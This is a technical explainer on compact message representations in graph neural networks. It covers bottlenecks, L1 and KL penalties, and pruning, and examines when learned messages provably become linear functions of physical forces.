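# Compact message representations in neural networks: bottlenecks, L1 and KL penalties, and when they make learned functions identifiable

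## What messages are, and what it means to identify them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers that pass vectors to one another. The designer doesn't choose what these vectors contain. A compact message representation is such a vector that the designer keeps small, either by limiting how many components it has or by adding a training penalty that pushes most components toward zero or toward a fixed distribution. The word "message" comes from graph networks, a family of neural networks that treat a system as objects (nodes) joined by connections (edges) and compute one vector for each connected pair. Much of the interest in keeping messages small comes from physics. A network that learns to predict how particles move has to represent how they act on one another, and if its messages are compact enough, a researcher can sometimes recognise a force in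 them. The open questions are when this happens, how much of it can be proved, and how to tell that it has happened.

### Four bodies in a graph network

Four bodies in a plane attract each other by gravity. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) represents each body's state with six numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for charge and one for mass. The task is to predict every body's acceleration from the four states at one instant.

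Every body feels the other three, so there are twelve directed pairs. For each pair the message function takes the state of the receiver and the state of the sender and returns a vector, the message. The network then adds up the three messages that arrive at a body, component by component, to give the pooled message. Finally the node function takes the body's own state together with its pooled message and returns the predicted acceleration. Writing φ for the message function, ψ for the node function and v for a state:

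predicted acceleration of body i = ψ( vᵢ , Σⱼ φ(vᵢ, vⱼ) ), with the sum running over all j other than i.

The network uses the same φ for all twelve pairs and the same ψ for all four bodies, so it can also run on five bodies or fifty. Both functions are ordinary multilayer networks. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020), each has two hidden layers of 300 units. The general graph network also has a function that computes one property of the whole system, such as its energy, but predicting accelerations does not require it. Training adjusts φ and ψ together to bring predicted accelerations closer to simulated ones, using data that contain no forces.

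The parallel with Newton is that a force belongs to a pair of bodies, forces add up to a net force, and acceleration is net force divided by mass. The architecture doesn't impose this parallel. Cranmer and colleagues offer it only as an explanation, since a message can have a hundred components where a force has two, and φ and ψ can become almost any functions. Even if a network splits the work in the Newtonian way, the message function can either compute forces and leave the division by mass to the node function, or divide by the receiver's mass and output accelerations. Tan and colleagues point out that the two arrangements are mathematically equivalent, and the formulas they extracted for two of their force laws did lack the receiver's mass.

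### Why good predictions do not fix what a component means

Suppose the message function returns the force, (Fx, Fy). If it is changed to return (Fx + Fy, Fx − Fy), the pooled message changes in the same way, and the node function can recover the net force by first taking half the sum and half the difference of the two components. Every prediction stays the same, but the first component is now Fx + Fy instead of the horizontal force.

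A proposition in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) covers the general case. If the next layer multiplies a hidden vector h by a matrix W, then replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, leaves the output unchanged, because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. So the network's function does not determine the coordinates of h. It does not determine the distances between hidden vectors either. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) points out that two networks can compute the same function but differ in which inputs they place close together.

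A node function with several nonlinear layers and enough capacity can undo any invertible change to the vector it receives, including nonlinear ones. But that vector is a sum of messages. If each message contained the cube of a force, the node function would receive a sum of cubes, and with two or more senders it could not in general recover the net force. Applying a linear change to every message is the same as applying it to their sum, which is not true of most other changes. A proof about messages can use this difference.

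Two networks can compute the same function without being equally likely to result from training. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) recommends comparing hidden vectors in a way that ignores rotations but not every invertible linear map, partly because rotations better match the symmetries of gradient descent. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, theory suggests that individual coordinates of the main hidden vector should be arbitrary, but in practice they are not. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately. A coordinate may therefore carry meaning because of the training algorithm, independently of the function the network computes.

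### A ladder of guarantees

If predictions leave this much freedom, "the message is the force" needs a qualifier. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) gives a common form for it. Choose a class of invertible maps. The learned representation identifies the true variables up to that class if some map in the class turns the one into the other. The smaller the class, the more the guarantee is worth. Here are four classes, from weakest guarantee to strongest, with the message that each might give for a force of (3, 4):

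| The message equals the force up to | Example | Value for the force (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| an arbitrary invertible map | (Fx³, Fy + Fx²) | (27, 13) |
| an invertible linear map | (2Fx + Fy, Fx + Fy) | (10, 7) |
| a rotation or reflection | (0.6Fx − 0.8Fy, 0.8Fx + 0.6Fy) | (−1.4, 4.8) |
| a signed permutation | (−Fy, Fx) | (−4, 3) |

In the first row, the message contains all the information about the force, but in a form nobody would recognise. In the second, each message component is a weighted sum of the force components, so messages add as forces do, and a reader who knows the four weights can solve for the force. Strengths are still distorted, because a unit push to the right gives a message of length 2.24 and a unit push upward gives one of length 1.41. A rotation removes this distortion. It turns the force (3, 4) into the message (−1.4, 4.8), which also has length 5, so a reader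 can tell how strong the force is without knowing the angle. With a signed permutation, each message component is one force component, possibly in a different position or with its sign flipped.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) formally defines two of these levels for latent variables, the unobserved quantities that generate the data. A representation ẑ is linearly identifiable if ẑ = Az for some invertible matrix A. It is identifiable up to signed permutation if each component of ẑ equals a component of z or its negative, with each component of z used once. The case ẑ = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection, lies between the two. *σ-PCA* (2023) uses "identifiable" more narrowly, only for cases where no rotation remains undetermined, because a rotation mixes the sources and a change of sign or order does not.

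Zheng and colleagues note that rotating a linearly identified representation gives another one, which predicts equally well but whose components are different mixtures. They imagine a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving the knife beside it. If one learned component mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife. A leftover rotation matters less for forces, because whoever wrote the simulation chose the horizontal and vertical axes, and a message that differs from the force by one fixed rotation is the same force in another, equally good frame. For reading a force, the step from linear map to rotation, which makes strengths readable, therefore matters more than the step from rotation to signed permutation.

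All of these are guarantees about every optimal solution of a training problem. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) calls identifiability a property of a model class that a network attains only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, add that it is always a claim about both the data-generating process and the learner's objective. If one trained network's messages match the forces, this shows that a match is possible, but a second training run could still produce messages that don't match.

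### Linear fits, formulas and the first experiments

The idea of checking messages against forces goes back to *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, a short workshop paper by Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019). They simulated a hanging string and systems of six bodies under attraction that falls off as 1/r or 1/r², where r is the distance. They gave the messages as many components as the force has, two in the plane and three in space. After training, they recorded the messages in 1,000 new simulations of each system and found that a linear combination of the true force components fit each message component closely.

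R² is the share of the component's variance that such a fit explains. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. Where messages have more components than the force, Cranmer and colleagues in 2020 kept only as many components as there are spatial dimensions, choosing those that varied most. For the KL penalty, described below, they ranked components by their divergence from the prior instead.

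An R² of 1 does not distinguish a rotation from any other linear map, since the last three rows of the table would all score 1. A message whose two components both equal Fx + Fy would also score 1 on both, although half of the force is missing. Detecting this requires fitting in the other direction, predicting the forces from the messages. A low score is ambiguous too. A wide message can contain the force as a weighted sum of many components, none of which fits it alone, and a message that carries accelerations fits the force badly when the receivers' masses differ. The test also requires the true force, so it only works for systems whose law is already known.

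Symbolic regression does not have that last restriction. It is a search over algebraic formulas for one that reproduces a set of outputs accurately and briefly. The programs in this line of work (*eureqa* at first, later PySR) keep a population of formulas, change and recombine them at random, and favour those that fit well and stay short. The result is a list with the best formula at each level of complexity, where complexity is a count of the operators, constants and variables. To choose from the list, Cranmer and colleagues in 2019 took the formula with the largest fractional drop in error per unit of added complexity. For one message component under the 1/r law they obtained

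(0.46 m₂Δy − 1.55 m₂Δx) / r²,

where m₂ is the mass of the sender and Δx and Δy are the separations along the two axes. Dividing the separations by r gives the direction of the pull, so this is the 1/r law, with −1.55 parts of its horizontal component and 0.46 parts of its vertical one. (The receiver's mass was not among the variables on offer, so strictly the formula describes force per unit of that mass.) On the ladder it belongs in the second row. In a pure rotation the squares of the two weights would add up to 1, and here they come to about 2.6, so the map includes at least some stretching.

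Training a network first makes the search for a formula much smaller. If the message function and the node function each required a search through a billion candidates, searching for both at once would involve a billion billion combinations. A trained network supplies inputs and outputs for each function separately, so two searches of a billion suffice. When Cranmer and colleagues ran *eureqa* directly on the raw simulation data, it found nothing meaningful.

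A failed search for a formula is weak evidence about the message, because the program may just not have found it. A successful search can also mislead. In 2020 the regression covered only the most significant component, so it did not show what the others contain. Tan and colleagues fitted two components per network, and for one spring system both formulas had the correct form but contained only the vertical separation, so together they do not determine the force. For a learned potential energy, however, only the formula can verify what the network has learned. The potential can differ from the textbook expression by terms that depend on masses or charges alone and do not affect the motion, so a linear fit to the true potential is not a valid test, and Cranmer and colleagues relied on symbolic regression instead. They applied both tests to their force networks, and in some cases the tests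 disagreed.

Messages are kept narrow because wide ones might let a network "cheat", as Cranmer and colleagues suggested in 2019. The message function would copy the sender's properties into the message, and the node function would compute the forces from the pooled result. This can work for the number of bodies seen in training but fail when another body is added. Networks with messages wider than the force did lose accuracy sharply on larger systems, but Cranmer and colleagues only presumed that cheating was the cause and did not look inside the networks to confirm it.

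Setting a message to exactly the right width requires knowing that width. The 2020 study therefore compared this hard limit, called a bottleneck, with two softer constraints on messages of a hundred components: an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of each component, and a KL penalty, which penalizes each component's departure from a standard Gaussian distribution. It also included an unconstrained network for comparison. Cranmer and colleagues' central claim is that a graph network that learns only to predict motion will learn messages that are linear transformations of the true forces if a bottleneck or an L1 penalty keeps those messages compact. Their conclusion does not extend this claim to the KL penalty. Elsewhere in the paper they expect "mathematical rotations of the true vectors", which is a stronger claim, but their derivation supports only linear transformations.

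## How a narrow message, an L1 penalty and a KL penalty act during training

A bottleneck changes the network itself by reducing the number of message components. The L1 and KL penalties leave the network wide and change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Most of their effect on a message can be derived from the formula for the loss.

### The loss

Cranmer and colleagues minimised a sum of three terms. For the L1 penalty it reads

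loss = (1/Nᵛ) Σᵢ |aᵢ − âᵢ| + (0.01/Nᵉ) Σₖ |mₖ| + 10⁻⁸ Σₗ wₗ².

The first term is the prediction error: the absolute difference between the simulated acceleration a and the predicted acceleration â, averaged over the Nᵛ bodies. The second is the message penalty. It adds up the absolute values of the components of each message m and averages over the Nᵉ messages. The third is the weight penalty, the sum of the squares of all the adjustable numbers w in the message function and the node function. Every network in the study has the first and third terms, and only the message penalty differs:

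| Network | Components per message | Message penalty | Weight of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | none | – |
| Bottleneck | 2 or 3, as many as the force has | none | – |
| L1 | 100 | sum of absolute values | 0.01 |
| KL | 100, each with a mean and a variance | divergence from a standard Gaussian | 1 |

Because the loss averages errors over bodies but penalties over messages, the strength of the constraint depends on the number of bodies. Four bodies exchange twelve messages. A change to one message affects one of four errors and one of twelve penalties, so enlarging a component by one unit lowers the loss only if it reduces the receiver's error by more than 0.01 × 4/12, or about 0.003. With eight bodies and 56 messages the threshold falls to about 0.0014. (One message function produces all the messages, so in practice this trade-off applies to averages over many pairs and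 not to each message separately.)

Random shifts of the training data also affect the messages, although they aren't a term in the loss. The program moves all the bodies together by a random amount, which Tan and colleagues report is drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3. Moving the whole system doesn't change the accelerations, so the shifts favour messages that depend on the separation between two bodies over messages that depend on their absolute positions.

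### The constant pull of the L1 penalty

Without the averaging, the L1 penalty adds 0.01|x| to the loss for a component with value x. Its slope is 0.01 both when x is 2 and when x is 0.002, whereas a squared penalty, 0.01x², has slopes of 0.04 and 0.00004 at those values. The squared penalty therefore has almost no effect on a component once it is small, so a component that is even slightly useful stays at some small nonzero value. The L1 penalty keeps shrinking a component whose usefulness is below the threshold until it reaches zero and stays there.

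A useful component incurs the same penalty per unit. Suppose one component carries the horizontal force, and the receiver's error grows by 0.3 for every unit the component falls short. With four bodies, shortening it by one unit lowers the penalty by about 0.003 but raises the error by 0.3, so it keeps its full length. The prediction error is also an absolute value, which helps the component stay there. With squared errors, the slope of the error would shrink as the prediction approached the target, and the component would settle slightly short of its best value.

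During training, unused components may not land exactly on zero, because each step has a finite size and can overshoot. Researchers therefore have to choose a cutoff to count how many components an L1 network uses.

### A way around the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty depends on the size of the messages, which the task does not fix. Halving the weights and offsets in the last layer of the message function halves every message, and so halves the penalty. Doubling the weights that the node function applies to the pooled message then keeps every prediction the same. Repeating both steps brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero with all hundred components still in use, so the prediction error and the L1 penalty alone do not force messages to be sparse.

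The weight penalty limits this, because larger reading weights cost something too. Let m be the average absolute size of a component and W the sum of the squares of the weights that read it. Shrinking the component by a factor s, and enlarging the reading weights to match, gives a total cost of

0.01·m/s + 10⁻⁸·W·s².

The combined penalty is smallest when s³ = 0.01·m / (2·10⁻⁸·W). If m and W both start at 1, the best s is about 79, and the combined penalty drops from 0.01 to about 0.0002. The weight penalty is so weak that increasing s can remove most of the L1 penalty before the weight penalty becomes significant.

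The remaining penalty still favours few components. At the best value of s, the penalty on a component is proportional to (m√W)^(2/3), where m√W measures how strongly the component influences the node function and is unchanged by rescaling. Replacing one component with two copies, each with half the influence, would multiply the penalty by 2 × (½)^(2/3), or about 1.26. The L1 term alone would not change, because two half-size copies have the same total absolute value as one full-size component.

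These calculations describe the minimum of the loss, and the trained networks appear to stop well short of it. For springs in two dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues extracted this formula from the leading message component of an L1 network:

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025.

Apart from the tiny constant, this is a mixture of the two force components. Its largest possible value at a given distance is about 1.5(r − 1), and the simulated force has a strength of 2(r − 1), so the message is about as large as the force. W would have to be about 500,000 for a component of average size 1 to be at the best scale. Spread over the 300 units in the first layer of the node function, this would require weights of around 40 each, which would be very unusual. Neither study reports these weights, but training probably ended before the component reached the best scale, because it runs for a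 fixed number of steps and the steps get smaller towards the end.

The weight penalty has even less influence in the replication by Tan and colleagues, because their printed formula divides it by the number of weights, and their networks have several hundred thousand. Even so, one of their L1 networks, trained on 1/r² attraction, produced a message component with weights of 1 on both separations, so its messages had not shrunk away either. The sparsity of an L1 network therefore depends on the course of training as well as on the loss, and a theorem about the minimum of the loss would not necessarily describe such a network.

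### What the KL penalty charges for

With a KL penalty, the message function outputs a mean μ and a log variance log σ² for each message component, so a message of 100 components requires 200 outputs. Each time the network runs, it samples every component of every message from the Gaussian with that component's mean and variance. The pooled message is the sum of the sampled messages.

The penalty for one component is the KL divergence between its Gaussian and the prior, which has mean 0 and variance 1:

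KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

Cranmer and colleagues print the KL penalty formula without its −1, and Tan and colleagues repeat the omission. The printed formula gives 0.5 for a component with mean 0 and variance 1, although the 2020 text correctly gives the divergence as 0. For a message of a hundred components, the omission adds 50 to the penalty. This constant doesn't affect training because its gradient is zero, but it has to be subtracted before the penalty can be read as an amount of information.

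Under the KL penalty, an unused component settles at mean 0 and variance 1, where the penalty is zero. The component is then pure noise, which accumulates when messages are summed, whereas an unused component under the L1 penalty is close to zero and adds almost nothing to the pooled message. A body that receives three messages gets a pooled component with variance 3, or a standard deviation of 1.7. With seven messages, the standard deviation is 2.6. A force in a plane needs two components, which leaves 98 noisy ones that the node function has to learn to ignore. If a unit in its first layer kept a weight of 0.01 on each, the noise reaching that unit from three messages would have a standard deviation of 0.01 × √(98 × 3), or 0.17.

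A useful component has to be less noisy than that, and the penalty rises as the noise falls. A component with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 costs

½ (1 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61) ≈ 2.3 nats.

(A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.) Nearly all of this KL penalty comes from the small variance. Each further halving of the standard deviation adds another 0.7 nats, so the penalty would be infinite for a noiseless message, such as one computed by an exact formula.

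The noise in useful components also adds up. Three messages, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, give a pooled component with a standard deviation of 0.17, and seven give 0.26. A network trained on four bodies and then run on eight therefore gives its node function noisier input than in training. Tan and colleagues avoid this by turning off sampling after training and using the means as the messages.

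A component with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean that is always 1 would incur a KL penalty of 2.3 nats and carry no information. The mean has to vary from pair to pair for the component to be useful. If the means average zero and the mean of μ² + σ² is 1, the average penalty is log(1/σ), which is again 2.3 nats for a standard deviation of 0.1. For a given ratio of signal to noise, this scale gives the lowest average penalty. Halving the means and standard deviations and doubling the reading weights, the change that defeats the L1 penalty, raises the KL penalty by 0.32 nats per component. Doubling the means and standard deviations instead raises it by 0.81 nats. So the KL penalty, unlike the L1 penalty, sets the scale of every active component by itself.

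### Why a KL weight of 1 depends on the units

Cranmer and colleagues note that a weight of 1 on the KL penalty corresponds to a standard variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into Gaussian codes and reconstructs the data from them. The error in a variational autoencoder is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data, so it is measured in nats, like the KL penalty. An absolute error in acceleration is measured in units of acceleration, and converting it to nats requires an assumption about the noise in the data, so a weight of 1 is not automatically neutral for this error.

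Using absolute error as the loss corresponds to assuming Laplace noise, whose probability density is proportional to exp(−|error|/b), where b sets the scale. The negative logarithm of this density is |error|/b plus a constant, so it matches the absolute error up to that constant when b is 1. A KL weight of 1 therefore amounts to assuming that the accelerations carry Laplace noise of scale 1 in the simulation's units. If the unit of acceleration were a tenth the size, every error would be numerically ten times as large while the KL penalty stayed the same, so a weight of 1 would act as a weight of 0.1 did before.

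The averaging in the loss changes the correspondence again. A variational autoencoder would sum the errors of all bodies and the divergences of all messages. In the printed loss, a nat of divergence in one message counts a third as much as a unit of error when there are four bodies, and a seventh as much when there are eight. Strictly, the assumed noise therefore has a scale of 1/3 or 1/7, although the simulated accelerations have no noise.

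None of this is a finding that either study reports. It follows from the form of the loss, and a simplified calculation shows what it could mean for the messages. Suppose one message component carries one force component, whose values have a standard deviation of S across pairs. Ignore masses, and let each body receive k messages. If the message has noise σ at the cheapest scale and σ is small, the noise in the predicted acceleration has a standard deviation of about √k·S·σ, and the average absolute error is 0.8 times that. The KL penalty for the component is log(1/σ). The sum of the two is smallest when

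0.8·√k·S·σ = 1.

Training should stop making the message more precise once the noise causes an average error of 1 in that component of the acceleration, regardless of how strong the forces are or how many messages arrive. The message should also leave out forces too weak to cause an error of that size when omitted.

Whether an error of 1 is serious depends on the system. Tan and colleagues list variances that correspond to a standard deviation of about 7 for springs and about 240 for charged particles, although a few close encounters probably account for much of the larger figure. An error of 1 is more than a tenth of the standard deviation for springs but less than half a percent of it for charged particles, so the same KL weight can be a severe constraint in one simulation and a mild one in another. The KL networks of 2020 did make errors of roughly the predicted size on springs (1.7 in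 two dimensions, 3.8 in three), but sampling noise can't be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues' KL networks also predicted badly with sampling switched off.

Choosing the weight separately for each system, or rescaling accelerations to a common spread before training, would test the KL penalty more fairly. Without either change, a poor result for KL messages is evidence against this penalty at this weight and in these units, but much weaker evidence against Gaussian priors in general.

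### Fixing the width in advance, or narrowing it step by step

A bottleneck adds no term to the loss. In a plane, it limits each message to two components, so the network has no spare ones to set to zero or ignore. The bottleneck does not fix the size of these components or how they mix the horizontal and vertical force.

The method depends on choosing the right width. If messages had only one component for a force in the plane, the pooled message would be a single number, while the net force has two components, and the predictions would suffer. If messages had three, the loss wouldn't penalize the extra component, so it could carry the sender's mass, a copy of part of the force, or anything else. The right width is obvious for a simulated force, but when nobody knows the system's law, the width is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

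Narrow messages may also be harder to learn. Cranmer and colleagues found the bottleneck less accurate than the L1 penalty when training time was limited, even though its width was correct. They speculated about a link to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large networks train well because they are likely to contain a small part whose random initial weights happen to be favourable. A message with two components has far fewer chances of a favourable start than one with a hundred.

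Pruning, which Tan and colleagues added in 2026, starts wide and ends narrow. The message begins with 100 components. At intervals during training, the program passes 10,240 examples from the validation data through the message function, measures how much each component varies, and multiplies the least variable ones by zero. The number it keeps follows a cosine curve:

components kept = 100 − 98 × ½(1 − cos πp), rounded down,

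where p runs from 0 to 1 over the first 65% of training. A quarter of the way through this period 85 components are left, halfway 51, and three quarters of the way 16. The cuts are slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again at the end. For the last 35% of training the network works with two components, like a bottleneck network, but one that had a hundred to choose from at the start.

A masked component can return while the schedule is running. The source code of SymTorch, the software package released with the paper, computes each new ranking from the outputs before masking, so a component returns if it comes to vary more than one of the unmasked components. It has little opportunity to improve, however, because the program multiplies it by zero. The prediction error therefore no longer affects it directly, and it changes mostly through the hidden layers it shares with the other components.

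The user must enter the final number of message components when setting up the package, although Tan and colleagues say an advantage of pruning is that the system's dimension need not be known beforehand. The schedule prunes down to that number and stops, whatever happens to the error. In their experiments the number was 2, the correct answer for forces in a plane. As implemented, pruning does not determine how narrow the message should be, though it may well make a narrow message easier to learn.

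The *Pruning Demo* in SymTorch's documentation illustrates the problem. A network with 32 intermediate outputs learns to predict y = 2.5x₀² − 1.3 sin x₄ from five inputs and slightly noisy data, and a linear layer turns the 32 outputs into the prediction. Pruning leaves 18 outputs after 10 of the 100 training epochs, then 11, 6 and 4, and finally 2 from epoch 50 on. Symbolic regression finds that each of the remaining two is approximately a weighted sum of x₀² and sin x₄. One output equal to y would have been enough, because y is a single number and the layer that follows is linear. Two remained because the user had asked for two, so their number is not evidence of two underlying quantities. The redundancy did not show up in the training error, which fell slightly as outputs were removed, from 0.0025 with 18 to 0.0019 with 2.

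Finding the dimension by pruning would require repeating the training with lower and lower targets to see where the error starts to rise. In this example, it should not rise even at one output, but for forces in a plane it should rise when the target drops from two outputs to one. With the L1 penalty, training determines the number of active components, within the limits set by the rescaling argument.

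### Which components to read

Messages in the bottleneck and pruned networks have only as many components as the force, so the researcher can examine all of them. In the standard and L1 networks, the researcher ranks components by standard deviation, on the assumption that a component the network relies on should change with the input, since a constant one carries no information.

Under the KL penalty, ranking components by standard deviation would fail if applied to the sampled messages. An unused component is noise with variance 1, and an active component at the scale that minimizes the penalty also has a total variance of 1, most of it signal. Their standard deviations are the same, but the divergence from the prior is 0 for the unused component and about 2.3 nats for the active one if its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Both studies therefore rank KL components by their divergence,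 and the code in SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs* averages it over all the messages in the test data before sorting. The missing constant doesn't affect the ranking because it would add the same amount to every component.

Both rankings can be misleading. A KL component with a constant mean far from zero scores high even though it carries no information, so the score is unreliable for a network that has not finished training. The standard deviation has a more basic weakness because it depends on the component's scale. Halving a component and doubling the weights applied to it can move it down the list without changing any prediction.

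Ranking message components by standard deviation probably does limited harm in an L1 network, because the penalty tends to shrink components that vary without being useful. A standard network has no such penalty, so the two components that vary most may be ones that the node function hardly uses. If they fit the force badly, the choice of components may be part of the reason. Pruning uses the same ranking in a network without a message penalty, and could mask a component that varies little but on which the node function depends heavily. Multiplying each component's standard deviation by the size of the weights applied to it would give a ranking that rescaling cannot change, but neither study ranks components this way.

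## Proof from summation: when messages must be linear functions of the forces

The reason to expect forces in a graph network's messages is that the network adds the messages before using them, and forces add too. Neither a narrow message nor a penalty on its size is defined in terms of forces. In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Cranmer and colleagues use this parallel between messages and forces in a short argument, which they present as a rough sketch. The argument relies on the sum, the width of the message and perfect predictions, but not on the L1 or KL penalty.

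### The argument in five steps

Let v be the fixed state of one receiving body, fₖ the force that sender k exerts on that body, mₖ the message from sender k, and ψ the node function. We ignore the receiver's mass, so ψ must output the net force.

1. Forces add, so the net force is Σfₖ.
2. The network predicts perfectly, so ψ(v, Σmₖ) = Σfₖ.
3. This holds for any number of senders, including one, so ψ(v, mₖ) = fₖ.
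4. Putting step 3 into step 2 gives ψ(v, Σmₖ) = Σψ(v, mₖ). Cranmer and colleagues conclude that ψ is linear in the pooled message.
5. If the message is as wide as the force, ψ has an inverse. Each message is then a linear function of the force from its sender.

Tan and colleagues repeat the derivation in 2026 with the same assumptions. Steps 3, 4 and 5 all need conditions that neither version states.

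### From additive to linear

Step 4 shows that ψ is additive, meaning that ψ(x + y) = ψ(x) + ψ(y). For a function of one number, this gives ψ(2x) = 2ψ(x) and ψ(x/2) = ψ(x)/2. In the same way, ψ(x) determines ψ at every rational multiple of x, but not at the irrational multiples. The additivity equation is known as Cauchy's functional equation, and it has extremely irregular solutions besides the straight lines through zero. If ψ is continuous, only the straight lines are possible. A network built from ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, is always continuous, so requiring continuity adds no restriction for such networks.

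The other condition is that the messages must be able to vary in every direction. Perfect predictions make ψ additive only on messages that the message function can produce, which need not include every vector of the right width. Additivity on a bounded range can still be enough to make ψ linear. *Characterizations of fractional operators via integral transforms* (2026) proves that a function on an interval from 0 to n is linear if it is continuous at a single point and additive whenever the sum stays inside the interval. The proof extends the function to numbers from n to 2n by splitting each into two smaller ones, and then keeps doubling the range. For vectors, *Characterizations of derivations* (2019) cites an extension theorem that requires the pairs on which additivity holds to form an open, connected set, so messages confined to a curve do not qualify.

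For step 5, Cranmer and colleagues write that ψ becomes invertible once the pooled message has as many components as the output. Equal width alone is not enough, because a linear map from two components to two can still flatten the plane onto a line. But if the model predicts perfectly and the forces on the receiver point in all directions, the node function has to produce outputs in all directions, and a linear map with two inputs can do that only if it is invertible. If all the bodies moved along one line, a message with two components would have one more than it needed, and the argument would not determine what the extra component contains.

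### A fixed number of bodies leaves an offset

Step 3 is about a receiver with a single sender. This case never occurs in the training data, so training doesn't test what the node function does with one message. The 2020 simulations contain four or eight bodies, which gives each receiver three or seven messages. Tan and colleagues used only four bodies.

A similar argument works without step 3. Keep the receiver's state fixed and let it have three senders. If two possible senders would send the same message, they must exert the same force, because exchanging one for the other leaves the pooled message and the prediction unchanged. The force is therefore some function g of the message. Now compare two situations. In one, the first two messages are m₁ + d and m₂; in the other, they are m₁ and m₂ + d. The pooled message is the same in both, so the net force must be the same, and

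g(m₁ + d) − g(m₁) = g(m₂ + d) − g(m₂).

Shifting a message by d changes the force by an amount that depends only on d. If g is continuous and the messages fill a connected region with some extent in every direction, then g must have the form g(m) = Am + b, where the matrix A and vector b are fixed. The node function is then ψ(p) = Ap + 3b for a pooled message p.

This is a version of Pexider's equation, f(x + y) = g(x) + h(y), in which all three functions are unknown. *Remarks on the Cauchy functional equation and variations of it* (2010) shows that, under mild conditions, the solutions are f(x) = c·x + a + b, g(x) = c·x + a and h(x) = c·x + b. For restricted domains, *Equivariant Perturbation in Gomory and Johnson's Infinite Group Problem. III* (2014) cites a theorem by Baker and Radó that the solutions on an open, path-connected domain are constant shifts of a single additive function.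 Connectedness matters for messages too, because if they fell into separate clumps, such as one for each kind of sender, each clump might have its own constant.

Solving for the message gives

m = A⁻¹f + c, with c = −A⁻¹b.

When the number of senders is fixed, a message of the right width is therefore a linear function of the force plus an offset, and the node function subtracts three times the offset. The five-step sketch does not allow for this offset, but the message formulas that Cranmer and colleagues expect all include it as a final "+ b".

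The recovered formulas often do contain a constant. One 2020 simulation has a force that switches off when two bodies are closer than 2, and the formula for the leading message component was

0.15rΔy + 0.19rΔx if r > 2, otherwise 0, minus 0.038 in both cases.

Two bodies that exert no force on each other still exchange a message of −0.038, about 4% of the largest value the component can take just beyond the switch. Tan and colleagues found a constant of 0.032 in a spring network with a bottleneck and 0.086 in a pruned network for charged particles. Pexider's equation allows such constants, but they are weak evidence for it, because symbolic regression can also add a small constant to compensate for an error elsewhere in a formula. For the 1/r law in two dimensions, a constant of −0.238 lowered the fit error only from 0.47 to 0.42, and the rule for choosing a formula favours the version without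 it.

An offset matters when the number of bodies changes. A network trained on four bodies learns to subtract three offsets. With eight bodies it receives seven, and the four it doesn't subtract act as a spurious force. In the 1/r example, four times 0.238 corresponds to about 6% of the pull of a unit mass at distance 1. The network may therefore lose some accuracy on larger systems even when the message has the right width and carries no extra information about the sender. Training on four and eight bodies together should remove the offset. If the same pooled message can come from three senders or from seven, the node function would have to correct for both 3b and 7b, so b must be zero.

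Trained networks are never exact. If every prediction may be off by up to ε, the two sides of the shift equation can differ by up to 2ε, so the relation between message and force can deviate from linearity by about that much over a single shift, and these deviations can add up over many shifts. Published test errors are also averages, so they are a poor guide to the errors in rare configurations such as close encounters, where the forces are strongest and the errors may be far larger.

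### How a wide message escapes

The shift argument relies on different sets of messages having the same sum. If messages have more dimensions than the force, the network can learn messages for which no two different sets have the same sum. It can then predict perfectly with messages that are not linear in the force.

Suppose each sender has a state consisting of one number s and exerts a force s³. The message function returns two components, (s, s²). For two senders a and b, the pooled message is

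p₁ = a + b and p₂ = a² + b².

From these the node function can calculate the product ab = (p₁² − p₂)/2. The sum of cubes is p₁³ − 3ab·p₁, which gives

net force = (3p₁p₂ − p₁³)/2.

This is exact for every pair of senders, and also for a single sender. It fails for three:

| Senders | Pooled message (p₁, p₂) | Output of the node function | True net force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 4) | 8 | 8 |
| 1 and 2 | (3, 5) | 9 | 9 |
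| 1, 2 and 3 | (6, 14) | 18 | 36 |
| about 2.58, 2.58 and 0.85 | (6, 14) | 18 | about 34.8 |

The last two rows have the same pooled message but different net forces. No node function could give the correct net force for both, so with three senders the error comes from the message.

With one or two senders, the example satisfies every equation in steps 1 to 4 of the sketch, but the node function is still not linear because the messages all lie on a parabola. Two points on that parabola never have the same sum as two other points, so there is no pair of situations to compare. A linear fit would also be misleading for this network. If s follows a standard Gaussian, the force explains 60% of the variance of the first message component and none of the variance of the second, although every prediction is correct.

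Four bodies give each receiver three senders, and the same trick works there with one more component. With a force of s⁴ and the message (s, s², s³), the exact net force is

(p₁⁴ − 6p₁²p₂ + 3p₂² + 8p₁p₃)/6.

Formulas of this kind follow from Newton's identities, which relate sums of powers to one another. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019) shows more generally that, when each sender is described by one number, a sum with M components is enough to represent every continuous function of up to M senders that ignores their order. With fewer components, some of these functions cannot be represented. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) extends this lower limit to functions that a network only has to approximate. The limit applies to arbitrary functions; a net force is already a sum, so it needs only its own two or three components. The sufficiency of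 M components matters most for messages, because a message that wide can carry all the senders' states to the node function without computing any forces.

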